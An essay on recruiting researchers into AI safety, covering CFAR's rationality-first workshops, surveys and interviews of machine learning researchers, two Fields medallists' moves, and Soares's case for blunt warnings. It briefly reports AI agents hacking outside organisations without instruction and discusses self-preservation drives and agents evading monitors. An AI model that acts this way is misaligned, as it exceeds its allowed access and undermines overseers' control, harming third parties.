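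CFAR went quiet after 2020. Salamon had come to doubt the value of getting many people to adopt the same account of the world, and thought she had done too much of this at CFAR and when recruiting for MIRI. CFAR (2025) returned with a series of posts about how its views had changed. It now calls itself "a" Center for Applied Rationality, employs its instructors very part-time, and ran pilot workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin in January 2026. In *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, Kingsley and pregreene announced another for autumn 2026. The invitation to the pilots listed several reasons to come, such as enjoying the company of rationality hobbyists, but AI safety was not one of them.

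Salamon now criticizes how the earlier workshops treated people. She writes that she was frightened about AI all the time and judged guests mainly by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate, or help spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people with other skills. Most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in some other way. In a comment on CFAR's 2025 announcement, a former employee warned people not to attend. They said some staff had agendas, often undisclosed, that could come before a guest's interests, though more than 95% of guests seemed to have had no problem. The comment described no specific incidents. Salamon thinks the November 2025 workshop didn't have the faults she saw in the earlier ones.

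### The deworming objection

A school that needs its students to reach a particular conclusion may stop teaching the skills that lead them away from it. The blogger Ozy made this objection after the 2016 announcement by imagining a CFAR devoted to deworming, the treatment of intestinal worms in poor countries. Much of the argument about it took place in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*.

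Knowing how to read a scientific study is important to reasoning well. But researchers disagree about how much good deworming does, so students who learn to read studies might become less enthusiastic about it. Staff at the imagined CFAR might avoid teaching the skill for that reason. Or they might teach it, notice that enthusiasm had dropped, and decide that reading studies makes people less rational. The second mistake is harder to catch, because the staff would believe they had tested their teaching and followed the evidence.

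One reply in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement* is that Ozy confuses believing something with acting as if it were true. A person can spend a career on AI safety while thinking there is only a 10% chance that it will matter. If so, CFAR didn't need to protect a belief that AI was probably the biggest problem, and could let students reach lower estimates without losing them. This is the best of the replies, but it works only if staff are content with students who leave with an estimate of 10% or 2%.

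Another commenter replied that the two causes differ. Deworming tablets are cheap and already exist, so a deworming charity mostly needs money. Nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, so the field needs people who think well, and CFAR would undermine its own aim of supplying them if it weakened its teaching. That gives staff a motive to teach honestly, though they could still fool themselves about which lessons count as good thinking. A third commenter thought that an organisation unable to tell a correct change of mind from a failure of reasoning would be bad at teaching rationality whatever its cause. That's true, but people misjudge this more often when their income and friendships depend on the answer, and at CFAR both gave staff reason to favour the same answer.

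Some donors made a similar complaint. One had attended a camp in 2011 and planned to stop giving. This donor expected staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI to discover and teach only the methods that supported that worry. The donor added that people working on AI risk have no measure comparable to the temperature, which people working on global warming can check. The donor also argued that if CFAR trained all the best experts, few people would be left who could tell it that it was failing. Another donor stopped giving and offered to fund a cause-neutral replacement more generously. One commenter on CFAR's announcement agreed that AI safety was important but predicted stronger pressure to accept the community's view of it, and believed people should think the question through for themselves.

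Others answered that CFAR had cared about AI from the start, so it was better to say so. Effective altruists have since had a similar argument about their own programmes. Some defend an open focus on AI as more honest, because community builders had always counted moves into AI careers as their main success. *The soul of EA is in trouble* replies that this assumes what is in dispute. If the aim was to help people do the most good they could, it mattered how they chose, and a programme that counts only one choice as success has given up that aim. Students who are told about the focus on AI know what pressure to expect, but they still face it.

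A recruiter who wants to avoid the deworming mistake needs to measure reasoning on questions unrelated to AI. Students could forecast hundreds of ordinary events before and after a course. If those who improve most also lower their estimates of AI risk, the staff should take the lower estimates seriously. If estimates fall among students whose forecasting got worse, something other than better reasoning is probably the cause. The same check applies when estimates rise, since four days with frightened instructors could raise a student's estimate without improving their judgement.

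### What happens if good reasoners settle on a few percent

Suppose the training improves people's judgement, and nobody knows in advance what they will conclude about AI. If most of them arrive at a high estimate of the probability of catastrophe, nearly all will find AI safety worth considering, and the programme will work as recruitment.

If most graduates end up below their break-even probability, the programme fails as a way to recruit people. More importantly, the organisers chose this approach because they trusted what good reasoners would conclude, so they should either lower their own estimates or explain what the graduates missed.

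The argument is mostly about moderate estimates of p(doom). In an invented group of 100 graduates of a reasoning course, 20 put p(doom) below 0.5%, 60 put it between 1% and 10%, and 20 put it above 10%. The table shows how many of them a recruiter could hope to interest, depending on the lowest p(doom) the recruiter treats as enough.

| Graduates' p(doom) | Graduates | Recruitable if 0.5% is enough | Recruitable if it takes 10% |
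|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 10% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Above 10% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The course and the students are the same in both columns, but the recruiter with the lower bar can approach four times as many people. The gap would widen if the graduates agreed more. If all 100 settled on 3%, the recruiter with the lower bar could approach all of them and the other could approach none. So if good reasoners converge on a few percent, teaching reasoning first fails as a way to recruit only if recruiters insist on high estimates.

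A bar of 10% also changes who joins. Some of the 20 graduates above it will have good reasons that the others missed, and some will have overestimated the probability. A recruiter who takes only those 20 will get disproportionately many people who overestimated, and the newcomers will then find that their colleagues all seem to agree with them.

The 0.5% bar is only a round number, since break-even probabilities differ from person to person. The hypothetical graduates may also be too worried. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If a course produced people who thought like those superforecasters, at least half would fall below even the lower bar, unless they added substantial probability for disasters short of extinction.

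Ordinary forecasting practice may not help much with estimates this small. A commenter on Salamon's announcement explained why the Brier score is a poor guide to them. The score for a single forecast is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. If an event happens, a person who gave it a 50% chance scores 0.25 and one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98, and someone who gave it one in a million scores almost exactly 1, a difference of only 0.02 even though the first probability is ten thousand times the second. Students who train on this score can become excellent at telling 40% from 50% but get almost no useful feedback on whether a risk is 1% or 0.01%, which may decide whether they should join. The commenter recommended a logarithmic score, which penalises extreme confidence much more heavily when it is wrong.

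### Reasons to teach that don't depend on the estimate

One argument for teaching reasoning first is that trained people will find AI alarming enough to work on. The other arguments hold whether graduates end up estimating a 2% or a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Salamon's main reason for teaching reasoning first was to improve research judgement. In a field where it is hard to tell whether a project is working, people who notice their own mistakes should waste less time. One of CFAR's defenders thought that AI researchers might dismiss the danger to avoid admitting that their own work was harmful, and that training could help them notice this. A critic answered that safety researchers have just as strong a motive to exaggerate the danger, since without it each would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both motives are plausible, so a course that teaches people to notice self-serving beliefs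 should cover both.

It's less clear that a short course improves judgement. The same critic argued that knowledge of a subject matters far more than general thinking skill, and that AI researchers who lack philosophy should work with philosophers, much as doctors do in medical ethics. Another participant in the debate recalled a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take. He and a team writing a textbook on judgement expected to finish in about two years. One member then remembered that 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years. The story suggests that knowing about a bias doesn't eliminate it, though training might still reduce it.

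The donor who had attended the 2011 camp thought these ideas could make a young engineer 10% to 20% more productive and help with making friends. That would be worth a week, but the donor had hoped for rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympians. According to *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, a sympathetic account, CFAR got better at helping people improve their lives but struggled to teach them to form more accurate beliefs, perhaps because most participants had no project that required accurate beliefs. If so, the training may help people already working on a hard research problem more than students who haven't chosen one.

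Contacts are a more certain benefit. Many guests told Salamon that they made friends at a CFAR workshop for the first time since finishing college a decade or more earlier, and she says staff designed the small classes and pair work partly for this. Guests also talked about what really drove their choices, and became able, at least for a while, to consider changing careers. A student with a p(doom) of 30% may have no idea where to start if they know nobody in the field, while one at 2% may join someone they meet who is doing interesting work. But people could also meet through other groups, such as a hiking club, and friendship is also how a group pressures newcomers to agree with it.

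Reasoning courses can also teach people to act on expected value instead of treating a 3% risk as zero. People who learn this are easier to recruit with moderate risk estimates, but some will conclude that they would do more good elsewhere, and instructors have to accept that if the course is to be honest.

### Evidence that it brought people in

CFAR had about 1,900 guests at programmes of four and a half days or longer, and it says some of them went to work at MIRI or helped to start the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A commenter in the 2016 debate gave the workshops more credit, saying that Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, attended and then helped to set up the institute and its Puerto Rico conference with other CFAR alumni. The commenter's impression was that the conference more or less brought in Elon Musk, who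 pledged $10 million to AI safety.

If a workshop caused even a small part of this, it may have been worth more than all the others combined. But the commenter didn't say what Tegmark and Tallinn thought about AI before they attended, or whether they would have organised a conference anyway. People who sign up for a retreat run by MIRI's close associates may already be interested in AI safety. The story is better evidence that CFAR introduced useful people to one another than that its classes persuaded anyone.

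Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety that had also supported a CFAR summer programme, gathered broader evidence in a survey between September and November 2020. It surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in longtermist causes, which include AI safety. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, staff and advisers invited people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. Respondents first described, without prompting, what had most increased their positive impact, then rated 34 listed organisations, writings and discussion groups.

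CFAR did well. It ranked in a second tier with OpenAI and the website LessWrong, scoring as high as the top tier on some measures and much lower on others. When respondents named the four or so factors that had mattered most to them, CFAR came fourth among the organisations, people and writings that the surveyors counted, though Open Philanthropy reports that fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named it. Answers varied widely, and many people named a parent, a degree or their own temperament.

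The result doesn't show that rationality-first recruitment works, because some of CFAR's credit came from something close to direct recruitment. CFAR was credited for its main workshops and for supporting two programmes that it ran with MIRI, one of them a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists. When a respondent named one of these joint programmes, the surveyors gave half the credit to each organisation, as Salamon had recommended. The published figures don't separate this credit from the rest of CFAR's score.

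Rose describes the data as mostly success stories, so the sample also leaves out people who would count against CFAR, such as someone who attended a workshop, disliked it and went into banking. Even the successful respondents reacted negatively to rationalist organisations and writings more often than to others, although some of these still scored well overall. Most of the reported influences probably dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey provides little evidence about the first camps and none about the workshops since 2025. Respondents knew that a major funder could see their names, which may have made some of them kinder in their answers.

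### Whether direct recruitment would have been cheaper

The survey's rankings don't account for cost, and CFAR's workshops were expensive. Participants paid $3,900 until 2020 and now pay $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, with aid for some. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* mentions a recommended grant of $111,757 for a specialised workshop for 45 promising AI students, or about $2,500 per student.

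At that price, training the 100 invented graduates would cost about $250,000. If one in ten of the recruitable ones takes up the work, a recruiter who accepts 0.5% gets eight people for about $31,000 each, and one who insists on 10% gets two for $125,000 each. If half of them would have joined anyway, the cost of each additional recruit doubles. A reading group on AI risk that cost $250 a student could reach 1,000 students for the same money, and would produce as many recruits as the first recruiter if eight of them joined. These figures are illustrative, and the workshop's recruits might be better researchers than the reading group's, but they would have to be much better to justify spending ten times as much per student.

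The survey gives some support to cheaper methods. Its top tier included the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and of MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as local and university groups. Respondents had first met these ideas at an average age of 20, when few people can spend $3,900 on a retreat. These results don't clearly favour direct recruitment, because Yudkowsky wrote at length about reasoning as well as AI, and a student group may begin with either. But they suggest that a recruiter who wants to teach reasoning first can start with a book or a weekly meeting.

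Teaching reasoning first compares better with direct recruiting when participants pay, since a workshop that covers its costs from fees brings in recruits for almost nothing. But CFAR relied on donations as well as fees, and a significant share of those fees came from effective altruists, many of whom a direct approach could presumably have reached.

Some people need no training to be convinced. One reader told Salamon that a short story about postage stamps had persuaded them of the danger about fifteen years earlier, when they knew nothing about Bayes' theorem. The reader thought that the argument is simple but most people don't take abstract ideas seriously, and that recruiters would do better to look for people who already do than to try to teach others to. Four days of classes would only delay talking with such people about which problem to work on.

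Others would have turned down a direct approach. A guest at CFAR's May 2016 workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose work on AI they doubted. They also disliked the subject's public image and didn't want to be associated with it, but they kept reading about it and were open to changing their mind. A recruiter can reach people like this by teaching reasoning first, as long as they don't feel tricked when they learn why the recruiter offered the course. Under Salamon's rule against methods that depend on students not understanding them, the organisers would have to say at the outset that they hope some students will choose to work on AI. They would also have to accept that some doubters will then stay away.

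## What has led technical researchers to take up the work

The evidence on whether p(doom) affects who joins AI safety is indirect, consisting mainly of a survey of opinions, a set of long interviews, a small test of reading materials, and what a few researchers have said about why they joined. A more direct test would be to ask several hundred researchers for their estimates and check a year later which of them had started working on AI safety.

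### Concern about a risk that seems overstated

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point agreement scale. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The survey did not ask for respondents' p(doom), despite the paper's title, or whether they would be willing to help.

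Someone who believes the chance of disaster is 3% but keeps hearing 50% will think that people overstate the risk, but may still want engineers to worry about a 3% chance. However, people can agree that researchers should be concerned without intending to change their own work.

For seven of the statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each of the three main groups. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

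| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
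| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

All three groups leaned towards expecting advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. They disagreed much more about whether people could still turn it off. Industry respondents gave the highest average rating to the claim that the risks are overstated, yet they also most firmly rejected the claim that safety work wastes time. A recruiter could therefore ask an engineer who finds predictions of extinction exaggerated to help with a safety problem that the engineer already thinks is worthwhile.

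The group averages come from very few people. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer, just as they were more likely to attend the Harvard discussion. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship during which Field ran the survey. Every average for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

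People who thought the risks overstated were also more likely to see future AIs as tools, to believe that we can always turn them off, and to want AGI sooner. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the contrasting outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and believe that researchers should be concerned. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either, since at least 14% agreed both that future AIs will be tools and that researchers should be concerned. This gives recruiters a reason to ask why someone's estimate is low. An engineer who believes AIs can always be turned off probably won't care that somebody else's p(doom) is 40%, but might be interested in testing whether the off switch works.

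Of the respondents, 47% were at least fairly familiar with the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. Only 21% were as familiar with instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

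That inference needs caution because the correlation was only -0.23, which means that differences in familiarity with the term account for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Other comparisons look stronger. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But fewer than 30 people knew that term, and some of them were presumably safety researchers. If all seven safety researchers knew it and rejected the claim about turning AI off, the figure for the others who knew it would be just over 20%. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, so teaching sceptics the vocabulary may not change their opinions.

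### Conversations changed beliefs more often than work

Field also tried to change respondents' minds by having each of them read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rate the same statements again. One text was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The third was an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *Wired* news story that didn't mention extinction or AGI.

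Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a small or moderate effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read. Some respondents distrusted the style of argument. One objected that a text drew conclusions by naively extending a trend, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

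Longer conversations seem to have done more. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers individually to understand how they viewed the risks. Nearly all had submitted papers to leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked whether highly capable systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether the systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Interviewees were split on both questions. Some thought developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them before release.

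Gates asked a smaller group whether they would do alignment research themselves, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. This probably overstates interest among researchers generally, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never arrive. Yet even in this more receptive group, most people said no. If belief in the risk were enough to recruit someone, far more of them should have said yes.

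Their reasons had little to do with the size of the risk. Many had other research interests, thought the problem was someone else's responsibility, or felt too far from the forefront to contribute. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems first. Among the 13 who were interested, almost all said they would need to learn more, or need incentives or a more specific research question. Trying to raise their p(doom) might have helped them learn more, but it would not have given them incentives or a research question.

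Five or six months later, 51% of those who replied to a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The follow-up took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so publicity about ChatGPT can't explain the answers. But there was no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please an interviewer they liked. The new actions could also have been small, such as reading a paper on alignment or mentioning the subject to a colleague.

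Gates's interviews lasted much longer than Field's readings and let people raise their own objections. Gates had time to respond when someone said AGI was impossible, and of the 30 people who said this at some point, 9 later gave a date by which it might exist. This may be why Gates got a stronger result, but the difference may also come from how the studies measured change. Field compared ratings before and after, while Gates asked people whether the interview had affected them. Neither study shows that conversation recruits more people per hour of a recruiter's time, and holding 97 long interviews takes far more time than sending out a link.

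Researchers have learned more about the subject since then. In 2022, 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, whereas two-thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The wording and samples differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain. AGI also looks much closer. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing machine learning methods could produce it. But AI systems began proving increasingly sophisticated mathematical results in early 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Recruiters will now meet fewer people who dismiss the subject because they think AGI is impossible.

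The need for a specific problem has lasted longer. In late 2025 the University of Sydney hosted a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety. The announcement, Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, says that many mathematicians want to contribute but have no clear way to start.

### Whether the materials researchers like leave out the risk

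Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, also asked 28 researchers with papers at leading conferences to rate introductions to AI safety. The participants scored each one for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They put a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt first, followed by a talk by Gates about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, another machine learning researcher. Writings by Ajeya Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which are popular with effective altruists, came last.

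In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation, and a focus on fear or existential risk. Steinhardt has described a similar divide. Engineers tend to start from problems in existing systems and expect some of them to get worse, while philosophers consider the most advanced systems possible and are more willing to use thought experiments.

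Twenty-eight people are too few to rank seven authors reliably, but later evidence points the same way. Field's respondents found Russell's text the most convincing of the four they read, although none of the four changed opinions much. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made, they often mentioned relying too much on theory and putting people off with weird or extreme views. But they had no measurements of how newcomers reacted, and they disagreed about which mistakes mattered. None came from MIRI, which many of them criticised and whose staff might have defended a blunter approach.

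Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's posts because they contain little about the risk. Steinhardt mostly argues that AI systems behave in new ways as they grow, and explains the danger only in part of the last of the four posts. One reader of the study guessed that a typical researcher would finish the posts and carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and why people fear a catastrophe. Another wondered whether an article unrelated to AI risk could have won. The ratings measured approval, and the participants didn't say whether the materials had changed their minds.

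This would be a serious problem if it affected what recruits work on. A researcher who joins because the work sounds like ordinary machine learning may choose a problem that is easy to publish on but has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. The field would grow while the number of people working on the danger stayed about the same. Gates noted that people in the field still disagreed about how far researchers must think in terms of existential risk to make useful progress on alignment, and considered the question important. Gates also said there was no data on what researchers think after reading or watching different kinds of material.

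Gates's talk is some evidence against the objection. It was entirely about alignment and existential risk, yet it was among the three best-rated items. Participants knew that Gates was running the study, which could have raised the score, but they freely criticised other parts of the material. Gates also reported what their colleagues thought, and so addressed objections that many of them shared. Researchers may be more willing to hear about extinction from someone who has first listened to them.

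Another reply was that a recruiter can start with a topic, such as unexpected behaviour in large models, and let people reach their own conclusions. Researchers who start there may be more open to the argument about extinction a year later, or may work it out for themselves. One commenter found this alarming and feared that recruiters would choose persuasive arguments whether or not they were true. The person who proposed the approach answered that recruiters should say only what they can fully stand behind, and said they would be happy for sceptics to use the same method on them. That is fair as long as recruiters don't hide why they care about the topic.

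Recruiters also have better evidence than they had in 2022, when they could offer researchers few examples of the danger in existing systems. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that AI agents inside the companies had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions, according to *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026). A recruiter can present these incidents as evidence, ask how to prevent them, and explain how the same failure could become catastrophic in a more capable system.

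A well-chosen problem can also keep a sceptic's work relevant. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% can study how to detect an AI agent that is evading its monitors, and the result will be as useful as if they had put it at 50%. But a researcher who has never thought about the catastrophe will find it harder to choose a relevant next project. Recruits who plan their own research therefore need to understand the argument for the risk, even if they think a catastrophe probably won't happen.

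### A worried mathematician and an unsure one

Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He used the occasion to announce that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He was very worried about AI. In 2025 he and Andrew Critch, a friend from a mathematics camp, had published a paper on ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all humans. He has told an interviewer that he thinks there is "a good chance" of human extinction, which is too imprecise to place in a probability band.

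Gowers explains in the post on extinction risk that Tsimerman made the move partly out of worry and partly because he didn't see much future in the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Tsimerman had told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students, because he feared he would be preparing them for a career that might not exist, and had already shifted his research towards AI safety. He most liked being the first to solve a hard problem, and he expected machines to take that away.

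The second reason makes it hard to tell how much Tsimerman's p(doom) mattered. He thought mathematics, his best alternative, was about to lose most of its value, which would have lowered his break-even probability. If he had expected another 20 years of satisfying research, he might have stayed in Toronto with the same fear of extinction. He might also have left with a much smaller fear once he expected no more satisfying research.

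Tsimerman still gave up a good deal. TOE, a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the award, described him as grieving over the decision. Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* ("The Future of Mathematics") reports that the decision drew harsh criticism. But Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that he took a leave of absence from the university, so he could go back. OpenAI presumably pays well too. Tsimerman thinks the best place to work on safety is inside a company that builds AI, although he also welcomed an open letter from AI company employees calling for the means to pause or slow development. Someone who thinks OpenAI adds to the danger would be less impressed that his worry led him to work there.

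In September 2026 Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and serves as scientific director. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The first full semester begins in January 2027. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems whose answers nobody knows. He doesn't ask them to share his fears before they come. His pitch is close to what Gates's interviewees had asked for, although "make superintelligence safe" is still far from a problem that someone could start working on.

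Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed to join the institute's scientific advisory panel. In the same post, Gowers says he was less concerned than Tsimerman and didn't know how worried to be. Because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the subject, and he thought mathematicians had suitable training. He did not cite a p(doom) as his reason for joining.

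Until recently Gowers had worried more about climate change. He had avoided reading about extinction from AI because he was afraid of what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he still took the danger much less seriously than Yudkowsky did. He decided to study the arguments properly when he accepted the seat on the panel.

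Gowers made a small commitment before he had any firm belief, and it led him to examine the question. Recruiters usually plan for the opposite order, in which someone hears the argument, becomes worried and then offers to help. Personal contact mattered too. Tsimerman invited him, and another mathematician who had turned towards AI safety gave him a copy of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner. He read it within 24 hours. The news about AI agents was also getting worse in those months, so the invitation doesn't fully explain his interest.

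Tsimerman had to move to another city, stop the research that had made him famous and put up with colleagues' disapproval. Gowers had to give advice, lend the institute his name and do some reading, and he could go on being a mathematician. Tsimerman gave up more and was also more worried. His higher p(doom) may explain why he was willing to give up more, but it could also have had no effect if he moved because he expected mathematics to disappear as a profession.

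Gowers's case shows that a researcher can start helping while unsure how large the risk is, but not that someone equally unsure would change jobs, which most of the field's work requires. Both men are also unusually prominent, and journalists don't write about mathematicians who were just as worried but stayed where they were. The institute could learn more from its first 30 visitors if it asked for their p(doom) when it invited them, asked those who declined too, and checked a year later who was still working on AI safety.

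## What happens when recruiters lead with very high estimates

Gowers agreed to help before he had decided how worried to be, but some recruiters prefer to tell newcomers straight away that AI will probably kill everyone, which amounts to a p(doom) above 50%. They do this partly because listeners tend to treat small probabilities as zero. A 1% risk of extinction is enormous in expected-value terms, but a recruiter who quotes it must explain why it matters, which isn't necessary with an estimate of 60%.

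Better wording can make people less likely to dismiss a small probability. A 1% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century, comes to about 820,000 expected deaths a year, which is more than malaria causes. People already act on some small probabilities when they buy lottery tickets or insure their houses against fire.

A very high estimate can also create urgency, especially when it covers a short period. Someone who expects a disaster within three years has no reason to wait until after graduation to help, but also has little reason to start a five-year doctorate, even if the field needs people with doctorates. Urgency is therefore more useful to a campaign that wants volunteers this month than to a programme that trains researchers.

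### The argument for plain speech

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that people who believe AI is likely to kill everyone should say so. He says listeners notice how a speaker seems to feel about a claim, so mentioning extinction apologetically encourages them to find it embarrassing. Soares describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

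Soares also thinks that cautious language hurt SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, one of its drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. He argues that nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports, so politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. He admits that the bill's defeat fits both explanations.

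Nate Soares's newer evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the months before it came out. He and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask for endorsements. Of about seven national security professionals, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also did well with people they could reach through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

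Few people who work in AI endorsed the book, and they are the group that recruiters of technical researchers should care about most. Some may have held back because of their employers. Endorsing a book is also much easier than changing jobs, and people can recommend one as important without believing its title. The responses show that some prominent people will listen to a blunt warning, but not that such a warning brings anyone into the field.

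Soares's advice doesn't require a very high estimate. He wants people to say what they believe, so a recruiter with a p(doom) of 3% should say 3% without apologising. He objects to people who think the danger is large but say that AI deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. One commenter on the essay agreed that the "even if" argument puts people off. In the commenter's experience, many critics of effective altruism think the movement's case for AI safety depends on that argument, and regard it as a trick.

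Soares added that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. Other commenters objected that they knew of informed sceptics who put it at about 1%, and the superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction are even lower. If a recruiter tells a sceptic that everyone well informed is worried, the claim will be false, and the sceptic may already know that.

Another commenter warned against treating a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid and may keep their objections to themselves. The commenter recommended stating the concern plainly while making clear which parts are harder to accept. For example, it's easier to persuade someone that AI will matter enormously than that an AI system might want to take control. Soares replied that it usually helps to consider what listeners already believe, and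 that he didn't want anyone to pretend to find a claim obvious.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke about the book at Harvard, and the audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and the organisers could match the two sets of answers for 89 of them.

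Kestin and Soares's *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from bands, and these figures are the bands' midpoints, so the median rose by one band. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents chose the same band both times. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

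The table groups the changes in estimates by how much people had already heard about the arguments. It leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
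| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | -4 |

Newcomers raised their estimates the most, which is encouraging for anyone who recruits students. Their confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. But an hour with one speaker doesn't justify much confidence about the future of humanity, and some newcomers may lower their estimates again after hearing other speakers.

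None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could better appreciate the objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Two people are too few to show that talks like this one make experts less worried, but the result doesn't support the idea that they raise experts' estimates.

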